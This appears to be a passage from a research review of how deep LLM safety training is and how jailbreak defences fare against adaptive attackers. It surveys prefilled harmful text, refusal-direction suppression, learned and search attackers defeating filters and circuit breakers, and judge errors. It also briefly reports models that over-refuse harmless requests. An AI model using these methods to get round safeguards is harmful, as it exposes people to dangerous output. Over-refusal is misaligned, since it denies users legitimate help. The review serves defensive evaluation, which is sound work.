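Reinforcement learning needs a separate argument because it scores whole replies. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) tracks how the expected harm of a reply changes with each token. The training signal at each position is the covariance between the choice of token and the resulting expected harm. If 99% of a reply's continuations are harmful whichever token comes next, no token is better than another, so training has nothing to reinforce at that position. Young proves that if the first k tokens settle whether a reply is harmful, all later positions contribute exactly zero to the gradient of expected harm.

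Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised. The proof supports this only when the opening of a response determines the outcome. If a model sometimes changes course partway through, training can reinforce that behaviour. And because all positions share the same weights, what the model learns at the opening can also affect later text. The proof does not cover methods that train a model's internal states directly, such as circuit breakers.

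Young's remedy gives a theoretical reason why recovery examples should work. It adds a reward for refusing after a harmful beginning, which raises the log-odds of a refusal token by a fixed amount b. If the base model would produce a refusal token with probability 0.1%, b = 5 raises this to about 13% and b = 10 to about 96%.

If models tend to continue whatever text is under way, harmful text should cause failures later in a response as well as at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting harmful text partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both went on to produce harmful output in more than 75% of cases. Training on recovery examples helped less here than at the start of a response. With 25 harmful tokens, the Llama model trained on these examples failed in 18.4% of cases when the text came mid-refusal and 3.8% when it came first, so its learned ability to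 recover depended partly on where the harmful text appeared.

Lyu and colleagues then trained on harmful text inserted at varying points, each time picking the point from which the current model was least likely to recover. This is a small minimax problem like the one Mądry and colleagues posed for images. Mid-refusal failures fell to 2.7%, but failures after a harmful opening were 6.5%, slightly worse than with ordinary recovery examples. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference after a harmful opening was larger, with 13.8% failures compared with 7.1% for ordinary recovery examples.

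### Whether the signal is still there late in a reply

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the harm internally without acting on it, or it may no longer represent the harm at all. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for this representation in *Any-Depth Alignment* using linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers the model computes at each token. If a probe can separate harmful from harmless replies, those numbers contain information about harmfulness.

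Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. In safety training, refusals come straight after this header. Zhang and colleagues inserted a fresh header partway through replies, at intervals of 25 tokens up to a depth of 500, and read the internal states there. Probes on these states classified replies with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, while probes on the last token the model had written did consistently worse. In a two-dimensional projection of the states, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the prompt and separated as the reply grew.

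Some of that improvement is unsurprising, since 500 tokens of plainly harmful text are easier to classify than a prompt. IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate safeguard classifier, also caught 95.6% to 99.6% of harmful replies at that depth. More notably, the model computes this information itself and still continues the harmful reply.

Zhang and colleagues used the finding to build two defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. In one, the server pauses at intervals, inserts a header into a copy of the conversation, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the server stops the original reply. In the other, a probe of the model's internal states at the header determines whether to stop the reply. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B when a reply already contains 500 tokens of harmful text, as a range over four benchmarks.

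| Defence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47–61% |
| Re-checking by letting the model write | 79–94% |
| Re-checking with a probe | 99.7–100% |

Recovery examples had delayed the failure but not eliminated it. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, showed a similar pattern, refusing less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Re-checking raised its refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

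The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and the version that lets the model write flagged 6.2%. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds. Some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the reply. The checks also work only if whoever runs the model chooses to run them, so they add no protection once an attacker has the weights.

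### Refusal and harm as separate signals

The probes suggest that a model can register harm and still fail to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that one direction largely controlled refusal in each chat model they studied. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a model's internal state, and a state can contain more or less of it. Strengthening this direction made models refuse harmless instructions, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. Both interventions need access to a model's internals, but the result matters to defenders because it means that behaviour built up over a great deal of training can depend on one narrow mechanism.

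Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can mediate refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these sets were clearly distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded the refusal.

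Many directions affect refusal, but they act almost like a single control. Strengthening it makes the model safer but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. A defender would do better to strengthen refusal only for harmful requests, which requires a separate signal for harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate internal directions. The harm signal was clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. To test the distinction, they appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harm direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second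 change therefore made the model readier to refuse without changing its assessment of harm.

The researchers also posted about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words directly, which is shallower than a decision to decline. This explanation fits Qi and colleagues' finding about response openings. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise found that the decision to answer and the judgement of a request's safety lie along nearly unrelated directions.

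A jailbreak could therefore work by weakening the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three types of successful attack that need only black-box access.

| Attack type | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
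| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request expressed as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The prompts in the middle row activated the refusal direction and still drew harmful replies, which is hard to explain if a single direction controls refusal. The return of the harm signal during the reply should also be interpreted cautiously. Chua and colleagues defined that signal as the difference between a model's average internal states in harmful and harmless replies, so a plainly harmful reply should score high almost by definition. They still used the signal in a defence, training models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together both before and during a reply. The average success rate of four standard jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B, without an increase in over-refusal.

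### What depth buys against an attacker who can only send text

Most of the tests of depth above give the attacker a power that someone at a chat window lacks, namely to write part of the model's reply. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered this to developers as a feature, but an attacker who can only send text has to get the model to write the harmful beginning itself. The chance that a prompt succeeds is then

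P(harmful reply) = P(harmful beginning) × P(continuing | harmful beginning)

Deeper safety training lowers the chance that a model continues a harmful answer once it has begun one. Suppose a prompt gets the model to begin a harmful answer in 1% of tries, and the model then continues 90% of the time, so the attack succeeds in 0.9% of tries. If recovery training cuts the 90% to 5%, the success rate falls to 0.05%, and the attacker needs about 18 times as many tries. The tests with varied sampling settings come closest to this situation, because the attacker can sample many replies but can't write any part of them. Recovery examples helped a lot in those tests.

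If a model mistakes a disguised request for a harmless one, it may begin an answer 95% of the time. Training it to turn back after an obviously bad start then helps only if the answer itself looks bad. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B with recovery-example training against AutoDAN, an attack that searches for readable prompts. The attack succeeded on 94% of 50 requests, compared with 92% for the model without this training. Recovery training did help Llama 2 against prompt attacks, but also increased over-refusal.

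Lyu and colleagues report better results for their own method against PAIR and TAP, two black-box attacks in which a language model writes and revises the prompts without updating its weights. On 200 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR's success rate fell from 7.5% to 1.0% (15 successes to 2) and TAP's from 5.5% to 1.0% (11 to 2). These results are encouraging but rest on few cases. For these attacks, they compared their model only with the original, so some of the gain may come from extra training on refusals in general.

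*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that words such as "exploit" and "vulnerability" accompany refusals so regularly in safety training data that models can learn to respond to the words and neglect the intent behind them. The supporting analysis is heuristic and uses a simplified model, but it would explain why models answer disguised harmful requests that lack these words and refuse harmless questions about computer security, two familiar errors that deeper safety training would not correct.

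Internal harm signals can help detect some disguised requests. On Qwen2, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from such signals identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safeguard classifier. Checks during the reply can catch more attacks, because a disguised request often leads to an undisguised answer. With a probe check every 25 tokens, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues cut the success rate of four prompt attacks on Gemma-2-9B from above 50% to 2%. Attacks are hardest to detect when the answer is disguised too. Chua and colleagues' code-based attacks produced the weakest signals both before and during the reply, and rewarding a learned attacker for getting past such checks would encourage attacks of this kind.

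Refusing partway through a reply also gives a learned attacker more feedback, because a reply that complies for two sentences and then stops can receive a partial score, while an immediate refusal would score zero. An operator can prevent this by withholding each reply until it passes a check and returning the same refusal whenever one fails, though users would wait longer for each reply.

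## Published defences tested against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions retested twelve published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

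### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add text around the user's request, such as a reminder of the task. Training defences update the model using a prepared set of attacks. Filters are safeguard classifiers. Secret-knowledge defences run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Nasr and colleagues attacked them in four ways:

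- A gradient attack, which needs the model's weights. They used it on only one defence, because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- A learned attacker. It started from a model with no safety training and received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
- A search attack, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts using the target's replies and a numerical score. It had up to 800 queries per case.
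- A public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants did not know whether a defence was active.

The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works regardless of how much computation an attack needs. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles emails, files and bookings. Some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions.

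| Family | Defence | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after untrusted text) | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (adds an optimised safety prompt) | Learned / gradient | 98% / 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (makes harmful replies break down into nonsense) | Learned | 100% |
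| Training | StruQ (trains on prompt injections) | Learned | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign (trains on prompt injections) | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel (checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task) | Learned | Over 80% |
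| Secret knowledge | MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which was tested with Llama 3.3 70B. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defence.

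The defences that train the model matter most for safety training. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's built-in attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier ones in image classification, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect against new attacks. Training worked on images when it searched for new attacks at every step, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

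Human contestants succeeded in every scenario, including 29 that the search attack also tried. Search succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, while search had a single run. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and search did better than the other two.

Some defences still made attacks much harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of contest submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But these rates are noisy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because of who took part and how often they resubmitted a successful prompt.

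### What the twelve results leave open

The study is less direct evidence about jailbreaks than its headline suggests. It tested ten of its twelve defences against prompt injections. It used the learned attacker against only four defences, two of which, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were built to stop jailbreaks. In both cases, the attacker's score used output probabilities, which chat users can't see.

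The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each original paper's benchmark, so the tasks and attacks differ from row to row. PIGuard's 71% is better than the other filters' results, but PIGuard also blocks a lot of harmless work, and a filter that does this will block some attacks as well. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74%.

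The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested included a commercial product, Google's Model Armor, but none was the full set of safeguards that a large developer runs. They also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. Planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only a limited range of tasks, but their omission is a reason not to read the study as proof that every possible defence fails.

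When the search attack succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, so the assumption of ample computing power matters less for this attack than it might seem. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how efficiently a learned attacker could do the same.

### Why static tests overstated safety

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo's standard one is a single template, and Nasr and colleagues ran both it and their search attack on four models with no added defence:

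| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (Llama 3.3 with injection training) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The static attack never worked on the undefended GPT-5 Mini, so even a defence that did nothing would have shown a 0% attack success rate on the static test. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in three quarters of cases.

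The first two rows show that MetaSecAlign's training helped much more against static attacks than against the search attack. It cut the static success rate sevenfold, which made the model look nearly immune. The search attack still worked almost every time, though its median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, an increase of about 2.6 times that hardly slows an automated attack.

Public attacks lose their value as tests because researchers usually found them against older models, and because developers can train on them, directly or through similar examples. A model can then learn to recognise a familiar template without learning a general defence. Nasr and colleagues found that when developers do run an optimising attack, they usually take it unchanged from earlier work and give it a small budget.

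Testing a model against many known attacks is better than testing it against one, but the highest success rate is more relevant than the average because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. Xu and colleagues ran thirteen attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average success rate was 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, the two models they rate as most robust. Individual attacks ranged from 1% to 79.5% on Claude and from 0% to 68.5% on o1-mini.

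Xu and colleagues' tests of five defences have the same weakness. Circuit Breakers cut the success rate of one strong attack on Llama 3 8B from 97% to 10%, but cut a multi-turn attack's success rate by only about a quarter. Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads the model's internal states, brought the success rates of most attacks close to zero. However, none of those attacks had been adapted to the filter, and Xu and colleagues call for tests with attacks designed to evade this kind of monitoring.

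### A standard attacker for evaluation

Researchers working on image classifiers eased a similar problem with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that anyone could run on a new defence. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) proposes an equivalent for jailbreaks. It criticises Nasr and colleagues' attacker for being too costly, depending on closed models and needing manual changes for each defence. The proposed replacement, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains an open model with 8 billion parameters as the attacker. The attacker has access only to the target's text output. A judge scores the target's replies, and the attacker learns from pairs of more and less successful prompts. It can train against one defence, or train once and then be used on new requests and models.

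The researchers compared IHO with older attacks on Llama 3 8B, with and without Circuit Breakers. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded at least once in 512 tries. IHO had not trained on these requests.

| Attack | No added defence | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimised with gradients (GCG) | 60% | 0% |
| Language model that revises prompts (PAIR) | 40% | 12% |
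| Many random variations (Best-of-N) | 72% | 12% |
| Earlier learned attacker (Jailbreak-R1) | 68% | 17% |
| IHO | 80% | 72% |

Judging by the first row, Circuit Breakers eliminates the problem, but in the last row it reduces the success rate by only a tenth. A developer who tested only with the older attacks would have reported a large gain in safety. The attackers differed less against two defences based on adversarial training, where IHO had success rates of 45% and 53%, compared with 38% and 45% for the best older attack.

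A standard attacker helps only if it trains afresh against each defence. IHO worked best when it had trained on a target about as robust as the one it attacked. A copy trained on a weak model did badly against a strong one, so a single released copy would soon become another static test. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating any one attack as the target to beat. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) tested small open models and concluded that how an attacker's training is set up matters more than which algorithm it uses. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the attacker's training was set up badly.

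### When the judge is wrong

IHO was trained on scores from the same judge that measured its success, so some of its successes may be the judge's mistakes. To check, one of the researchers labelled a sample of replies without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. Automated judges had overstated success by up to 213%, enough to make a true rate of 20% look like 63%. After correction, IHO still succeeded more often than the strongest older attack, but the correction was especially large for the model with Circuit Breakers, so the 72% in the table is probably well above the true figure.

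A larger audit suggests that such errors are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had marked as harmful. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack. Human labellers judged 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a stricter standard would have given a lower figure.

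Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and found them only slightly better than guessing. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

The comparison with a coin flip needs qualifying because the audit included only replies that one judge had already counted as successful attacks. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Xu and colleagues got much better results. Their best judge, which combines several models' assessments, gave a success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the rate from human labels, and the safeguard classifier LlamaGuard came within about 8 points. The difference in samples may explain much of the disagreement. Judges can do well on ordinary replies but badly on borderline ones, which an attacker rewarded by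 a judge will tend to produce.

A judge's false alarms distort results more when an attacker makes more tries. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 512 independent tries per request is over 99%. The model would therefore appear to fail on almost every request. This inflates success rates most for attacks that rely on many tries. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

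One remedy for the judge's false positives is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. If the same harmless phrase triggered all ten flags, they would provide little more evidence of a successful attack than one.

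Judges also miss harmful replies, which makes a defence look better than it is. The audit could not measure how often this happens, because people labelled only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a judge could mark a reply as safe when the model apologises and then complies.

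Nasr and colleagues' results are less prone to these errors because they checked their successful attacks by hand, and AgentDojo tests whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, such as sending an email. The automatic check still sometimes failed in the contest, and human judges had to decide appeals.

### The gap in capability

A more capable model may be better at working out what a user really wants, which could make it harder to trick. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were open models with their safety training removed so that they would not refuse. They used four existing methods in which a language model writes the prompts, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro,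 a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and stronger targets failed less often. What mattered most was the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues put the exam scores a (attacker) and t (target) and the success rate s on a log-odds scale, where logit(p) = log[p ÷ (1 − p)], and fitted a straight line for each target. The median line was

logit(s) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

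The predicted success rate is 31% when the attacker and target both score 60% on the exam. It rises to 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, and falls to 8% if those scores are reversed. The paper forecasts from this curve that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. Attackers' success also tracked their social-science scores more closely than their science and engineering scores, perhaps because persuasion helps.

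Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores, which Panfilov and colleagues tentatively attribute to unusually intensive safety training. The Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models were about as resistant as expected from their scores.

The curve describes attackers with fixed weights, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for learned attackers. Training can make a model much better at attacking without raising its exam score. This was less of a concern at the time because attackers trained on one target often did poorly on newer ones.

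IHO's results give more reason for concern. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* tests the 8-billion-parameter attacker against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider also runs a content filter. Within 128 tries, an attacker trained directly on that system succeeded on 85% of requests and one trained on the open model Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5%, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. These rates come from the judge, and the estimates stayed high after correction using human labels.

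This shows that a small model can learn to break a heavily guarded commercial one, so a developer shouldn't assume it is safe just because its model is more capable than the attacker's. It is not a direct test of the curve, because the researchers did not measure the capability gap and allowed about five times as many tries as Panfilov and colleagues.

### Conditions for a convincing test

Taken together, these studies imply several requirements for anyone who wants to show that a defence is robust:

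1. The attacker should know how the defence works and train or search against the complete system, filters included. If the developer used one attacker to train the defence, the test needs a new one.
2. The attack should continue until more tries stop helping. Results should give the success rate at several numbers of tries, for the most successful attack as well as on average.
3. The same attack should run on the model without the defence. An attack that fails there too, as the static one did on GPT-5 Mini, reveals nothing about the defence.
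4. People should check a sample of the replies the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed, and the published success rate should include the correction.
5. Skilled people should also try to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues suggest that its developers start with themselves, since they know its weak points, and then make it easy for outsiders to try.
6. The test should measure how many harmless tasks the defended system still completes.
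7. The conclusion should state the attackers, their access and their budget. A failed attack shows only that those attackers did not find a way through with the resources they had.

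## Training experiments without a learning attacker

A defence can pass an adaptive test only if its training prepared it for new attacks. Developers can try to achieve this without training an attacker model. One family of methods computes attacks from the defender's own gradients during training, and another trains the defender to reason about a request before answering. The computed attacks cover only the kinds of change that the method searches over, and most of the reasoning methods train on prompts collected in advance.

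### Optimised text

Early attempts at adversarial training for language models used fixed lists of attacks and achieved little. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, got better results with a method called R2D2, which keeps updating its attacks as the model changes. The attacks come from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose token swaps that make a harmful reply more likely. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore reuses its attacks:

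1. Training starts with a pool of 180 attack strings, each paired with a harmful target text.
2. At each step, the method draws eight strings from the pool and improves them against the current model with five rounds of GCG.
3. The model trains on the improved strings, and they go back into the pool.
4. Every 50 steps, fresh strings replace a fifth of the pool, which keeps the attacks varied.

The loss has three terms:

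L = −log(1 − P(target)) − log P(refusal) + L(ordinary chat)

The first loss term pushes the model away from the harmful target. Its value is 0.69 when the model gives the target a probability of 50%, and only 0.01 when the probability is 1%. The second term pulls the model towards a fixed refusal, and the third trains it on normal conversations so that it stays useful.

After 500 steps of R2D2 training, which took 16 hours on eight processors, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a comparable model without the training scored 6.5. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as the prompt-rewriting attacks PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include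 several kinds of attack.

The training made the R2D2 model less useful than its MT-Bench score suggested. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked with "Could you please". Polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests. Nearly all the harmful training prompts were commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

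This problem did not show up on standard benchmarks. Safety tests wrapped each prompt in the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn, but widely used knowledge tests such as MMLU did not. A model could therefore refuse most requests in chat and still score well for usefulness. R2D2 did badly when Xhonneux and colleagues used the template to ask it 40 harmless questions in the same commanding style. Later work has mostly used R2D2 as a baseline.

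### Small changes to embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to avoid the slow search over text. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gradients can adjust those numbers directly. The resulting attack usually corresponds to no text that anyone could type, but it takes ten gradient steps where R2D2's takes about 2,570 passes through the model. Their method, continuous adversarial training, uses this objective:

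min over w of E[ −log P(safe reply | x + δ) + log P(harmful reply | x + δ) ] + L(ordinary chat)

Here x is the list of embeddings for a harmful request, and δ is the change to x that makes the harmful reply most likely while moving each token's embedding by no more than a small distance ε. Each training step finds δ for the current model, then updates the weights to favour the safe reply despite δ. The harmful reply's log-probability can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs that nearly stop the training signal once either term is low enough. The CAPO variant instead trains towards a fixed gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, measured relative to the original model, and needs no ordinary chat data.

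By their count, training needed at least 299 times less computation in total than R2D2. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to their version of the Zephyr model, compared with 40% for Zephyr with R2D2, and their version refused far fewer harmless questions. Fine-tuning in the same way without attacks did not make the model more robust, so the improvement came from the attacks. Larger values of ε made models more robust but less capable.

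The results varied a lot between models. PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B after standard continuous training. After training with CAPO, no attack succeeded against Phi-3-Mini in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 requests. If the requests were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all 40 about one time in twenty.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks can substitute for GCG, which takes more compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size yields with four data points. Both attacks use gradients, so we can't infer from the correlation how well embedding attacks predict the success of an attacker who rewrites the request.

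Researchers are still developing the method. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for using it: searching for strong jailbreak prompts at every step takes too much computation. It also tries to explain in theory why training on changed embeddings protects against typed attacks.

### Changes to activations

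Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the model, to its activations, the internal states that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that these states represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so training there might reach the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour. Earlier versions searched for any change that spoiled the good reply. Theirs searches for a change that produces a particular bad one:

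attacker: min over δ of L(harmful reply | activations + δ)

defender: min over w of L(safe reply | activations + δ)

For each harmful request, gradient steps find a bounded change to the activations at four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt's tokens. The defender then trains to refuse with those changes in place. Separate training on harmless conversations, or a penalty for drifting from the original model on them, limits side effects.

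The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column adds attacks on both embeddings and activations to ordinary refusal training.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the reply begins with harmful text | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
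| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone helped against most attacks but not against PAIR, the only one in the table that rewrites the request in ordinary language. Adding internal attacks to the training helped against all of them but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the successes their judge counted may have been false alarms, so the true attack success rates could be lower. They also jailbroke the trained Llama 3 model with prompts they found by hand.

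Later tests have been less favourable to adversarial training in general, as IHO's success against two such defences showed.

### Why small internal changes don't cover rewording

Training on every change within a distance ε protects the model, at best, in a small neighbourhood around each training prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the typical length of an embedding. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of typical length at right angles to each other, the distance between them is √2 times that length. Swapping one token for the other therefore moves that position 14 to 28 times as far as training allowed. A reworded request swaps most of its tokens and usually changes their number, so no small perturbation δ turns the original into the reworded version.

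The same argument applies to the suffixes that GCG adds, yet training on embeddings protected against those. The protection must therefore come from generalisation, and we can't predict from the guarantee within ε when that will happen. The reason may be that a suffix leaves the harmful request intact and pushes the model's internal state towards agreement, roughly as δ does, whereas rewording can change what the model takes the request to be. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that attacks in which another model reworded the request suppressed the target model's internal harm signal before the reply began.

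Enlarging ε until it covers reworded requests would teach the model to refuse harmless questions as well. A harmless question about stopping a computer program can be closer to a violent request, in its words and embeddings, than a well-disguised version of that request is, so a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the disguised version would also contain the harmless question. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish classic adversarial training, which makes a model's output change smoothly with its input, from defence against jailbreaks, which has to restrict what the model can output whatever the input.

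### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers follow that second approach. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the internal states behind harmful text break down when they occur, whatever prompt led to them. The training needs no attacks at all. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself:

L = a × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + b × ‖h_old − h_new‖ on harmless text

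Here h_old is the internal state of the frozen copy, and h_new is that of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

1. Both copies read a harmful request and a harmful answer to it.
2. The first term pushes the new model's states away from the direction they used to have, until nothing of it remains.
3. Both copies read harmless conversations, and the second term keeps the new states close to the old ones.
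4. Over the course of training, a falls and b rises, so the emphasis moves from disrupting harmful states to preserving useful ones.

When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its internal states diverge from their usual values and the text turns into nonsense. The harmless set also includes refusals, so that the model can still decline politely. Zou and colleagues found that leaving them out made the model more robust but less capable.

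The method was known partly for resisting attackers who could change the input embeddings without limit. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate with a few simple changes to an existing embedding attack, reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. That attack needs the model's weights, and Schwinn noted that the result might not carry over to more realistic attackers. Nasr and colleagues' learned attacker, which had access to output probabilities, later reached 100% too.

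In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related defence, X-Boundary, on newer models. They trained it on multi-turn attacks, in which the user spreads a harmful request over several messages. With this defence, Llama 3.1 8B stayed safe in 97.9% of scripted attacks from one benchmark, but in only 52.0% of conversations from a set of human-written jailbreaks. Qwen3 8B stayed safe in 27.4% of the human-written conversations, barely more than the 22.3% without the defence.

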